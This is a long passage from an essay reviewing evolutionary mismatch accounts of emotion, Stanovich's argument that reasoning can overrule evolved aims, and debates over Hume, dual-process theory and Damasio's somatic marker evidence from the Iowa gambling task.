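Unpleasant feelings are not necessarily mismatches. Yong and colleagues point out that anxiety about a threat, pain after a loss and stress during competition all occur when the mechanisms behind them are working normally in conditions like those of the past. A man who can't sleep because he may lose his livelihood is suffering, but people have always had reason to worry about that. Calling his worry a mismatch would require identifying a new condition that makes it excessive or useless. Without this distinction, any modern unhappiness would count as evidence for the mismatch hypothesis.

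It can be hard to tell whether an evolved mechanism is misfiring or doing what it evolved to do, as with postpartum depression. Mothers of newborns in modern societies often have little help from relatives, and they breastfeed less and get less sun and exercise than mothers in traditional societies. One hypothesis is that these conditions cause postpartum depression by increasing inflammation, which activates a mechanism that slows people down when they are ill. Another is that the depression is an adaptation that makes a mother invest less in a baby when conditions for raising it are poor, for example when she has no support. Both predict more depression among unsupported mothers, and Li and colleagues report that the correlations found so far fit both. Sunlight might help to separate them, because the first hypothesis predicts that it affects depression and the second gives no obvious reason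 why it would.

Yong and colleagues also propose the more specific hypothesis that new features of social life, such as huge populations, steep inequality and social media, make people feel more competitive and often make competition itself fiercer. New physical surroundings, such as noisy streets without trees, should instead cause tiredness and general stress. City residents usually face both kinds of change. If the hypothesis is right, crowds and conspicuous wealth should predict rivalry better than a lack of parks does, while a lack of parks should better predict fatigue.

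Yong and colleagues give several reasons why modern social life might increase competitive stress. People evolved to judge their standing in a small group, and now compare themselves with a vast number of strangers. The signs of success they see are easy to fake, and some people even rent the interior of a private jet to take photographs for social media. Comparisons that used to come and go can now continue all day. Yong and colleagues suggest testing this last idea by showing people the same material in either one long session or several short ones. If they are right, the long session should cause more competitive stress.

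Yong and colleagues predict that people's responses will depend on how they see the contest. They expect people to withdraw if they think they can't win and feel free to stop, as followers of China's "lying flat" movement have done by giving up on conventional success. They expect people who think they might win and don't feel free to stop to try harder and take more risks. If those people then fail, Yong and colleagues expect them to blame themselves when the contest seemed fair, which can lead to depression, and to turn on others when it seemed rigged.

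Since the hypothesis allows for withdrawal, effort, depression and aggression, almost any reaction could seem to confirm it. Researchers can test it properly only if they first find out whether people think the contest is winnable and fair. Yong and colleagues recognise the risk of a "theory of everything" and acknowledge that researchers have rarely studied the social and physical changes together.

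### Harmful values

Emotions can also do harm when the environment has not changed. Sripada and Stich argue that most emotions depend on a person's norms, goals and values, which they call a value structure. People learn many of these from others, and the ways they learn can spread harmful values as well as useful ones.

The main example is disgust at forbidden food. People and many other animals can develop a lasting aversion to a food after a single illness within about 12 hours of eating it. About 30 per cent of Americans report such an aversion. The mechanism is very sensitive, presumably because eating poison twice is worse than giving up a harmless food, so people often become averse to a food that didn't make them ill.

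A whole society can come to find a nutritious food disgusting because a respected elder once had an upset stomach and developed an aversion to it. Sripada and Stich follow an account by the anthropologists Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete, in which people who see someone recoil from a food start to dislike it themselves. While the aversion is rare, it spreads mainly when a prestigious person has it, because people tend to copy those they admire. Once it is common, it spreads because people copy the majority. Eventually they come to think that eating the food is wrong as well as disgusting, and may punish anyone who eats it.

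Natural selection can still favour this sort of copying. Someone who wants to hunt as well as the best hunter can't easily tell whether his success comes from his arrows, his route or what he refuses to eat, so it makes sense to copy all three. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found in mathematical models of cultural evolution that selection favours copying successful people, or the majority, when the environment varies moderately and it is hard to find things out for oneself. On average the copier gains, even though some of what he copies is useless or harmful. Sripada and Stich therefore call the failures inevitable, since they would have happened in the ancestral environment too.

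The pattern of food taboos fits this account. Taboos differ enormously between societies but hardly at all within them. In Boyd and Richerson's models, differences between groups fade if people try foods and decide for themselves, but persist if people copy the majority. Sripada and Stich describe their case as circumstantial, and its weakest part is the claim about harm. A taboo that deprives people of good food may also have benefits, such as binding a group together, and the models don't measure how much a particular taboo harms the people who keep it.

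If they are right, returning to older conditions will not always fix a harmful emotion. Living in a smaller, quieter place would not help someone with a harmful food taboo, but a change in what their neighbours eat might.

### What a mismatch claim has to show

Li and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a mismatch must specify what the mechanism evolved to do, the rule it follows, and the cues and results for which it evolved, and then show that the cues or the consequences have changed. Their criteria don't include harm, and Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, agrees that a mismatch need not be harmful. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats. Where there are no cats, these mechanisms can't perform their function, but the mice are better off. Other philosophers restrict the term "mismatch" to harmful cases.

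Either definition is workable, but someone asking whether a reaction is maladaptive needs to know whether it does harm. For that purpose, a claim of maladaptation has to establish the mechanism, the past condition it depended on, how that condition has changed, and harm by a named standard.

Inactivity and heart disease are a good test case, although the mechanism is in the body rather than the mind. In *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) use people who live by hunting, gathering, herding or small-scale farming as the best available stand-ins for ancestral populations. These people are five to ten times as active as adults in industrial societies. Estimates for the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia are both over 15 hours of moderate or vigorous activity a week. Activity protects the heart by keeping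 the arteries elastic and reducing inflammation. Most people in industrial countries now get far less of it, and cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death worldwide. The harm to well-being is obvious, but the harm to evolutionary fitness is less clear, for the same reason as with diabetes.

Several kinds of evidence support the claim. Heart disease is rare in these small societies, though they also differ from industrial ones in diet, medical care and much else. Signs of poor heart health become more common when the same population adopts an industrial way of life, so differences between peoples can't be the whole explanation. People in industrial countries who are about as active as the Hadza also have similarly low rates of heart disease. Some of them may exercise because they are healthy, but that would not explain the other two findings. There is less genetic evidence. Lea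 and colleagues want examples of gene variants that were once beneficial and now cause disease, but they know of only a handful of clear cases.

Fear of snakes is a more familiar example, but it meets only part of the test. Sripada and Stich include snakes among the recurrent dangers that people probably evolved to fear, along with heights and enclosed spaces. City dwellers rarely meet a snake and are in much more danger from cars, which are too new for natural selection to have produced a fear of them. It is harder to show that this mismatch does harm. A city dweller who dreads snakes misses little by avoiding them. Most people learn to be careful near a road, and a dread of traffic as strong as some people's dread of snakes would make it hard to get to work. Sripada and Stich argue only that especially strong fears, which may have been harmless or even useful in the past, now cause serious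 trouble.

The claim that social media causes status anxiety through a mismatch is weaker still. Yong and colleagues describe ancestral bands of 100 to 150 roughly equal people, who could regain lost standing by being generous or useful. Social conditions have clearly changed since then, but the mechanism is less clear because nobody has established whom people automatically compare themselves with. Yong and colleagues cite research in which people compared themselves with several shifting groups. Until someone specifies how people choose these groups, it is hard to say how a mechanism for monitoring rank should respond to a stranger's follower count.

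Yong and colleagues cite some evidence that likes and similar measures of popularity make people feel worse, particularly when everyone can see them. But this needs no evolutionary explanation. Anyone who cares about their standing, for whatever reason, and mostly sees other people's successes will think they are doing worse than they are. The experiment with long and short sessions could help distinguish the two explanations. Everyone in it sees the same successes, so the simpler explanation gives no obvious reason why one long session should be worse than short ones.

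The right remedy depends partly on what causes the harm. Australia has banned social media for children under 16. Yong and colleagues think the harm comes largely from seeing too much of strangers and acquaintances, so they would rather have platforms show people more from their close friends. This might preserve more of social media's benefits than a ban would, but they present it as a suggestion, not a proven remedy.

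### Unknown ancestors, recent selection and flexible minds

The philosopher David Buller, in *Adapting Minds* (2005), argues that we know too little about how our ancestors lived to say in detail what problems their minds evolved to solve. Their conditions also varied from place to place and kept changing. Present-day hunter-gatherers are an imperfect guide, and Lea and colleagues warn that no living population is ancestral. It can also be hard to say what counts as "novel". Cofnas discusses vegetarianism, which looks new because our ancestors ate meat, but old because every society has rules about food.

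Defenders can reply that a mismatch claim requires knowing only the condition a mechanism depended on, not everything about ancestral life. The account of moths and lamps requires only that the sky was brighter than the ground. We can be just as sure that no early human ate refined sugar or saw a photograph, but much less sure that bands were small and egalitarian or that people could easily recover lost status. Buller's objection therefore does little to weaken claims about food and exercise, but it considerably weakens claims about social life, including most claims about emotions.

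A related objection is that natural selection has continued since the Stone Age. In 2015 Iain Mathieson and colleagues reported signs of selection on genes related to diet, skin colour and immunity in DNA from 230 people who lived in Europe and western Asia between 6500 and 300 BC. The ability to digest milk in adulthood became common in Europe only in the past few thousand years.

Humans have continued to evolve since farming began, so we shouldn't assume that a reaction has stayed the same since before then. But ten generations of industry and two of computers have left little time for selection to adapt us to recent inventions. A change in one gene, like the one that lets adults drink milk, can also spread much faster than a complex new mechanism can evolve. Selection in one place can also create a mismatch in another. The clearest genetic case in Lea and colleagues involves variants that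 protect against a parasite found across much of Africa. Many African Americans have inherited these variants, which increase their risk of kidney disease.

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes questions whether the mechanisms are genetic. She argues that many distinctively human abilities, including imitation and understanding other minds, are products of culture that children learn from the people around them. If emotional reactions are also learned this way, they could change within a generation or two, and there would be no reason to expect them to suit Stone Age conditions.

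Some reactions probably are like this, and the mismatch hypothesis is the wrong explanation for them. But learning can lag behind events, as it did among the southern students who still bristled at insults long after their families had stopped herding. It can also fail when conditions change. Cofnas points out that a learning mechanism does its job only if it leads to the kind of behaviour that made it useful in the past. A child who discovers which shop has the best sweets has learned successfully, but what she has learned no longer leads her to nourishing food. *Two Different Mismatches* also describes developmental mismatch, in which an adult's environment differs from the one they knew as a child. Someone who grew up among violent people may have learned to be wary for good reason, and still be wary in a safe town thirty years later.

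The last objection is that people are doing very well. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, who considers mismatch one of the most useful ideas in evolutionary psychology, notes that modern people have plentiful food, medicine and the safest surroundings in human history. For much of our evolutionary history, about half of all children died before age five, and now the great majority grow up. He adds that this is unsurprising, because people built the modern world to suit themselves.

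Yong and colleagues accept that modern life has reduced violence and lengthened lives, but reply that such successes can hide costs that appear later, such as loneliness and illness in old age. This is true, but it is not a good enough answer. Most people would rather be ill in old age than die in childhood, and if every benefit can have a hidden cost, no evidence of progress could count against the mismatch hypothesis. They are more persuasive when they admit that reducing mismatch does not improve everything. In one series of experiments, more natural surroundings improved people's mood and lowered their physical stress but did not make them more creative.

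A better reply is that we can't judge any particular reaction by the general success of modern life. Central heating and vaccines have made people safer without changing how they react when a stranger insults them.

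## The case that reasoning can overrule evolved aims

Someone whose evolved reaction does harm can change their surroundings or try to overrule the reaction by thinking. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that people can overrule such reactions, and often should. The title comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described living things as robots that genes build to get themselves copied, and who thought that only humans could rebel against their genes.

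### How a person's goals can differ from what spreads their genes

Genes that helped to build bodies good at surviving and reproducing left more copies. Genes have no desires, so their "interests" are shorthand for whatever increases their share among rival genes. Stanovich thinks most people have the relationship backwards when they suppose that genes exist so that people can reproduce themselves. People who hope to live on through their descendants will soon be a very small part of them. A child has only half of a parent's genes, and the share roughly halves with each further generation, to about one thirty-second after five.

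Genes can fix more or less exactly what a bacterium does in each situation, but that would not work for an animal that lives for decades and meets situations none of its ancestors met. Stanovich compares such an animal to a vehicle on Mars, as the psychologist Susan Blackmore explains in a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*. Engineers can't steer the vehicle in real time because their signals take too long to arrive, so they give it general goals and enough intelligence to work out the rest. A review in the magazine Prospect gives a thought experiment in which you have your body frozen for 500 years and design a robot to carry it out of danger. The robot has to be clever because you can't foresee every danger, but a clever robot might start to pursue aims of its own.

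People are in the same position as the robot. They evolved desires that usually led to children, such as the desire for sex, rather than a desire to copy their genes. A couple who use contraception satisfy their desire for sex without having children, the result that made the desire spread.

Stanovich and Richard West therefore separate evolutionary rationality, which serves genetic fitness, from instrumental rationality, which serves the person's own goals. Someone who walks round a hole in the road is rational in both senses, and Stanovich and West think the two standards coincide in the vast majority of everyday situations. But the standards can conflict, as in a game of guessing the colour of a light that is red 70 per cent of the time and green otherwise, in random order. Someone who always guesses red is right 70 per cent of the time. Rats and people tend to guess red about 70 per cent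 of the time and green about 30, which makes them right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Gerd Gigerenzer has shown that natural selection could still favour this habit. Competition is one possible reason, because if every animal went to the richer of two feeding places, an animal that went to the poorer one would have it to itself. A student who guesses lights for money has no rivals, so the student earns less by following the habit.

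Stanovich and West suggest that automatic responses closely follow what used to spread genes, while deliberate thought mainly serves the goals of the whole person. If they are right, people whose automatic responses conflict with their own goals can stop to think and act on those goals instead.

### What an override requires

This argument relies on dual-process theory, which Güss and Powell (2026) still count among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. Stanovich calls the automatic side of the mind "the autonomous set of systems". Its processes, which include recognising faces, keeping one's balance and cravings, run when something triggers them, whether or not the person wants them to. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define deliberate thought as thinking that uses working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold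 in mind at once, and that allows people to consider situations that are not real or have not happened yet.

Prospect's example is a diner who disliked a dish on an earlier visit and doesn't want to order it again. She hears that the restaurant has a new chef, imagines how the dish might taste now, and changes her mind. To do this, she has to keep the dish she imagines separate from the one she remembers. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* treats the ability to maintain this separation as the key feature of deliberate thought.

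People also have to notice that they need to think. In a later book, *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, Stanovich divides the deliberate mind into an "algorithmic" part, which keeps the imagined alternative going, and a "reflective" part, which detects the need to interrupt the automatic response. A clever person who rarely questions first impressions has the capacity to override them but seldom uses it. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) point out that measures of both thinking dispositions and capacity correlate with performance on many reasoning tasks. People also need knowledge, so that they can find a better answer after rejecting their first one.

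An override can fail at any of these points, as the Linda problem shows. The original version asks people to rank eight descriptions of Linda by probability, including "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Linda's concern for social justice makes her sound more like a feminist than a bank teller, so the second description seems to fit better. Many people probably stop there because the answer feels right and nobody tells them it is wrong.

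Someone who does stop to think needs to know the rule that makes this answer wrong: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where the last term is never more than 1. If 5 per cent of women like Linda are bank tellers and 90 per cent of those tellers are feminists, then 4.5 per cent are feminist bank tellers. They must also keep this rule in mind while ranking six other descriptions, even though the vivid picture of Linda suggests the opposite. If tired or distracted, they may lose track and return to the answer that felt right.

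In a 2006 review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, the philosopher Sven Walter objects that a class in probability would help with the Linda problem but merely exercising one's analytical skills would not. Stanovich's later work accepts this by treating knowledge as a separate requirement. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on rationality, takes up the argument in *The Crazy Robot's Rebellion*. He describes override as the skill of noticing when one is relying on intuition and, if the judgement matters, applying logic or probability theory instead. People need to have learned these methods beforehand.

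Stanovich and West gave 150 students the Linda problem, and 121 made the mistake. The 29 who avoided it scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT, the American university entrance test. The effect size was about 0.75, so the average student who answered correctly had a higher SAT score than about 77 per cent of those who didn't. The gap was much smaller when the problem used counts instead of probabilities. The SAT gap also differed between versions of a task that involved checking a rule of the form "if p then q". Only 17 of 214 students solved a version about travel destinations, and their SAT scores were much higher than the others' (an effect size of 0.8). When the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 21, 143 of 215 solved it and the effect size was only 0.35.

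Stanovich and West explain the pattern by the need to override intuition. Intuition and logic give the same answer to the drinking problem, so students need little cognitive capacity to get it right, but the two give different answers to the Linda problem. The results also count against the defence that people who "fail" the Linda problem have read it more sensibly than the experimenter, since abler students might be expected to read more sensibly. But the SAT rewards people for taking artificial questions literally, so the students who solved the Linda problem may have been better at seeing what an examiner wanted, which is a different skill from pursuing their own goals.

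### Whether evolutionary psychologists confuse the two standards

In their 2003 chapter *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals: How evolutionary psychology misconceives human rationality*, Stanovich and West accuse evolutionary psychologists of confusing what serves genes with what serves people. A habit of judgement that helped people's ancestors leave descendants may not get anyone what they want today. According to Prospect, Stanovich also thinks that Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Gigerenzer overemphasise specialised mental mechanisms and hardly seem to recognise the general reasoning that could correct them.

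Evolutionary psychologists can reply that they draw the distinction themselves. DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick, in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, write that the mind evolved to make adaptive inferences, not logical ones. Cosmides and Tooby go further, arguing that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by formal methods, though they accept that those methods are useful for modern purposes such as producing scientific knowledge and understanding markets.

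But someone choosing a mortgage has modern goals, and learning that her mind is well designed for other purposes won't help her judge whether to trust her first impression of the interest rate. The charge of confusion is fair against anyone who defends a choice made today by arguing that it would once have spread the chooser's genes, though not against these writers at their most careful.

Walter raises a harder problem for Stanovich by asking how getting the Linda problem wrong could have benefited anyone's genes. He asks the same about another of Stanovich's examples, in which people prefer insurance at $80 a month with no deductible to insurance at $40 a month with a $400 annual deductible. The first policy costs $960 a year and the second costs between $480 and $880, so the second is always cheaper. It is hard to see how preferring the more expensive policy would have helped anyone leave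 descendants.

Stanovich and West explain the Linda error as the result of a conversational habit. Listeners automatically assume that a speaker mentions details for a reason, which makes it much easier to understand and cooperate with other people, so they treat Linda's politics as a clue. The habit could have spread because it was useful in conversation, even though it gives the wrong answer here. But people themselves benefit from it nearly every time they talk to someone. A student who gets the Linda problem right is correcting a generally useful habit in an unusual case, which hardly amounts to acting against genetic fitness. Contraception is a much clearer example of a person's goals conflicting with genetic fitness.

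### Bad goals and borrowed goals

Deliberate reasoning also evolved, as Stanovich accepts, so it presumably helped to spread genes in the past. But the reason an ability evolved doesn't limit what people can later do with it. Our ancestors may have raised more children because they could plan ahead, and a couple can now use the same ability to make sure they have none.

More worryingly, people can reason just as well in pursuit of bad goals. A jealous man who stops to think may only plan a more effective revenge. Goals can also come from other people. Stanovich uses Dawkins's word "meme" for an idea that passes from one person to another, and argues that an idea can spread without being true or helping the people who hold it. Advertising, for instance, can persuade people to pay twice as much for a branded product that is no better than the unbranded one.

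Intelligence does not reliably protect people from such ideas. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, which summarises Stanovich's later work, cites a survey of a Canadian Mensa club, whose members have high scores on intelligence tests. Of those surveyed, 44 per cent believed in astrology and 51 per cent in biorhythms, the theory that fixed cycles govern a person's good and bad days. One club can't show how common these beliefs are among intelligent people, but it does show that people who do well on reasoning tests can hold them.

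Sometimes the automatic response is better than the belief that would overrule it. Blackmore describes Stanovich's example of Huckleberry Finn, who wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck feels guilty because of what he has been taught, but his sympathy for Jim is a better guide. Stanovich concludes that people need to examine the values they absorbed without thinking, as well as their evolved impulses. They also need to ask which of their desires they want to have. In Walter's example, someone who wants another slice of chocolate cake can ask whether she wants to want it.

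She can only answer by appealing to other things she values, and she may have absorbed those without thinking too. Stanovich calls the task "Neurathian", after the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding a ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. So people can't judge all their goals at once from a neutral position, and two people who reason carefully from different values may never agree.

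Blackmore asks why, in that case, anyone should side with the person. One could rationally put the whole ecosystem first, or care more about great science and literature than about any human being. Part of the answer is that pursuing one's own goals need not be selfish. A woman who gives up flying to protect the ecosystem is still doing what she thinks matters most. But Blackmore is right that biology can't settle what should matter most. People who know that a desire evolved because it spread genes still have to decide whether to keep it.

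### Whether thinking comes in two types

Dual-process theorists usually describe automatic thought as unconscious, effortless, unintended and hard to control, and deliberate thought as the opposite. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown these features go together, and that psychologists should stop dividing thought into these two types.

In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* reports Melnikoff and Bargh's point that people can't help thinking of 10 cents, yet think of it only if they are trying to solve the puzzle. The response is therefore intentional but beyond their control,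 so it fits neither the automatic nor the deliberate type of thinking.

Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, reply that the theory needs only one defining difference between the two types of processing, and that the other features don't have to accompany it. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a difference unrelated to anything else would predict nothing. They also quote several of their opponents describing the two types with the kind of feature list those opponents now reject. Evans and Stanovich had already answered a similar complaint in *Theory and Metatheory in the Study of Dual Processing*, arguing that testable predictions come from models of particular tasks, not from the general framework.

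Melnikoff and Bargh are right about the lists of features used to separate two types of thinking, but Stanovich's argument doesn't need those lists. Override requires only that some responses start automatically and that people can stop or replace them by thinking, whether or not the mind or brain contains two separate systems. The criticism is a stronger objection to the idea that automatic responses serve the genes and deliberate ones serve the person. For example, many adults know automatically that seven times eight is fifty-six, but they learned this response rather than evolving it.

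### Fast answers that are already right

People who solve a tricky problem after deliberating have usually got it right on their first, fast attempt too. The traditional account holds instead that they solve it by correcting a wrong first answer. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments that test this account by asking for two answers. People first respond as fast as they can, often while memorising something else so that they have little capacity left for deliberation. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like. In one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, making it harder to deliberate lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 per cent.

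Even people who give the wrong answer often seem to sense a problem. In one task, people win a prize if they draw a red marble, and they can draw from a tray with one red marble in ten or a tray with nine in a hundred. Many choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives them a 9 per cent chance of winning rather than 10. On tasks of this kind, people who get the answer wrong tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do when intuition and logic agree. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule out a moment's deliberation before the first answer, since the theory doesn't specify how long deliberation takes.

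De Neys also finds a logical flaw in the traditional account. If people start to deliberate because their intuition conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give, they must already have deliberated in order to detect the conflict. De Neys suggests that the conflict is between two intuitions. If their strengths are I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

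and the person starts to deliberate when U rises above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. Someone whose intuition favours the large tray with a strength of 0.9 and the small tray with a strength of 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.4, and simply picks the large one. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.8, uncertainty is also 0.9 and the person stops to think. They go on thinking until one answer is clearly stronger. It may be the wrong one, because people can also use the time to find reasons for what they already wanted to say.

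Miroslav Sirota, commenting on De Neys's model, points out that even a very uncertain person may not want to think hard about a dull problem. So the disposition to deliberate, which Stanovich stressed, still matters.

Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, concede that older work "overemphasized the importance and frequency of the override function". They deny that recent theorists thought only deliberation could produce the right answer. *The Robot's Rebellion* already allowed that goals people first pursue deliberately can become automatic with practice. They add that some statistics teachers know the basic rules of probability so well that they can't understand why their students find them difficult.

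This suggests that people can do much of their reasoning in advance. A student may learn with some effort that a combination is never more probable than any of its parts, and years later see the mistake in the Linda problem at a glance, without having to override anything. It is less clear that the woman with the phone could learn to take insults calmly in the same way, since problems about marbles and baseball bats rarely make anyone angry.

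## The case that reasoning depends on emotion and mostly serves it

Many philosophers and psychologists think reasoning depends on emotion, so they reject the usual picture of the two as opposing sides, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some mean that reasoning alone never gives anyone a goal. Others mean that people without normal emotions make bad decisions, or that most reasoning just defends conclusions people have already reached. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

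### Whether reason can set a goal

David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739) that reason alone can never move a person to act, and that it can never oppose a passion, his word for any desire or emotion.

Hume argues that reasoning works out abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts, and the total wouldn't move him to act if he had no use for it. Similarly, people don't care that one thing causes another unless they care about at least one of the two. Hume concludes that reasoning can direct a desire towards whatever will satisfy it, but can't produce the desire.

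Hume then argues that only an impulse can hold back another impulse. If reason alone could stop an angry man from hitting someone, it would have to give him an opposing impulse, and it could then also move him to act when he wasn't angry. Hume holds that reason can't move anyone to act, so he concludes that it can't hold anyone back either, and that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

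People do sometimes hold back. Hume explains this by "calm passions", such as kindness to children or a general wish for their own good, which move people without stirring up much feeling. Reasoning is calm too, so people confuse the two. Strength of mind, he says, is the calm passions winning against the violent ones. On this account, an angry woman who puts down her phone because she has work in the morning wants sleep more than revenge, and she used reasoning only to work out that she couldn't have both.

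Hume allows that a passion can be unreasonable in a loose sense, if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. He says the passion then gives way at once, as his longing for a fruit stops when someone convinces him that it doesn't taste good. Desires like this may end that quickly, but an emotion can outlast the false belief behind it, as when a man is still seething after he learns that an insult was meant for someone else.

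Reasoning can also show people that their desires conflict. Suppose a man will pay £1 to swap tea for coffee, another £1 to swap coffee for cocoa, and another £1 to swap cocoa for tea. After three swaps he has the tea he started with and £3 less. None of his preferences rests on a false belief, but once he sees where they lead, he has a good reason to change one. A follower of Hume can reply that this bothers the man only because he wants to keep his money. That may be true, but the man has still changed what he wants by thinking about it.

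In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a harder case, a man who cares about pain as much as anyone else, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. He has made no mistake about facts or means, yet many people would call his preference irrational. If they are right, reason can criticise a goal itself. Hume's followers can answer that the man is extremely odd but not irrational, and philosophers still disagree about this.

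In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argues that the brain's reasoning systems can set different goals from its emotional systems. Hume would object that reasoning alone cannot make those goals attractive.

People can overrule an evolved aim whether or not reasoning mostly serves emotion. In Stanovich's example, a couple who use contraception want to have sex and don't want a baby, and both desires could come from emotion. The couple need reasoning only to work out how to satisfy both.

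### Patients who reason well and choose badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that people need emotion to choose well even when they already know what they want. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996), he describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area at the front of the brain. They had been intelligent and successful, and after the damage they still scored normally on tests of intelligence, memory, language and logic. But they had trouble planning a day's work, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money.

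They also showed less emotion than others would have expected. Damasio's team tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. The patients reacted normally to a loud noise, but not to pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did react to the pictures.

Damasio proposes that the brain learns to link a type of situation with the bodily feelings that followed it in the past. When a similar situation comes up, the feeling returns, or the brain imitates it, marking an option as good or bad. Damasio calls these signals somatic (bodily) markers. A person may not notice them, but they quickly rule out some options and leave fewer to reason about. Someone without them has to work through every option and outcome, which is slow and prone to error.

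His team built a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task, to reproduce the patients' problem in the laboratory. Players start with a $2,000 loan of play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100 and every card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B win $1,000 and lose $1,250, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D win $500 and lose $250, a net gain of $250. At the start, players don't know the wins or penalties in any deck.

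The team compared 44 healthy people with six patients. The healthy players tried all four decks, gradually came to prefer C and D, and stuck with them from about halfway through. The patients kept returning to A and B until they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly in the seconds before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients never did, although they reacted normally after losing money.

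For *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew. They concluded that healthy players start choosing from the good decks before they can say which ones are good, and that without unconscious help "overt knowledge may be insufficient" for good choices.

### What the card game shows

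Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said. The 1997 questions were vague ("Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game"), and people may not mention a guess they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay on average, and name the one they would choose if they had to stay with it. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most students could identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. They identified the good decks more reliably in their answers than they chose them during play.

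This means no unconscious signal is needed to explain why healthy people do well, though Maia and McClelland accept that it doesn't rule one out. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the new study included no patients and did not measure skin conductance.

The skin measurements also have problems. The bad decks in the original game had the biggest swings between winning and losing, so players may have been sweating at the risk. Maia and McClelland describe a version in which the good decks had the bigger swings. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. *Go for broke* (Russo, 2017) reports a game in which players had to lose as much money as possible, so the bad decks were the right choice. Players learned to choose them, but their skin responses had no consistent connection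 with poor choices.

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies of healthy people and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and doing well in the game. Sweating therefore accounts for about 5 per cent (0.22 squared) of the variation in how well people play. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was even smaller, and Simonovic and colleagues suspect that studies which found nothing often went unpublished.

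A correlation between players also can't show what happens within one player from card to card. In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models* (2025), Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 people. When players sweated more than they usually did, the odds that they were about to take a card from a risky deck went up by 14 per cent, mostly in the first 30 draws. If sweating worked as a warning, it should presumably have lowered the odds. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the signal may steer people towards safety only once they have some idea what the decks do, but their data did not clearly show that its effect changed during the game.

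The patients may also have failed at the game because they couldn't give up a choice that had started well. A player who draws only from deck B wins $100 on each of the first eight cards and then loses $1,250 on the ninth, according to the list of cards in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, and their patients did about as well as healthy people.

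So the game is weak evidence for bodily signals in particular. But Maia and McClelland report that some patients could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. In a simpler test, patients with damage in the same part of the brain noticed that the rewards had switched but kept making the same choices. Damasio would say that they lacked the feeling that would have made them act on what they knew. Maia and McClelland reply that the damage could have broken the connection between knowledge and action in some other way. Either way, these patients had the information they needed to override a habit but couldn't use it.

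Even if reasoning depends on emotion, more emotion does not necessarily improve it. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* (2024) reports that disgust unrelated to the cards interferes with people's choices in the same game.

### Threats and promises

The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), gave another reason why people might do better with emotions than without them. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises the idea as emotions acting as a "commitment device". Guilt stops people cheating even when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more by it than they recover.

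In Frank's example, a man owns a $200 briefcase, and getting it back from a thief would cost him $300 in lost pay for a day in court. If he decides by calculating, he will let it go, and a thief who knows this can safely take it. But if he has a temper, he will go to court whatever it costs, so a thief who knows this will probably steal from someone else.

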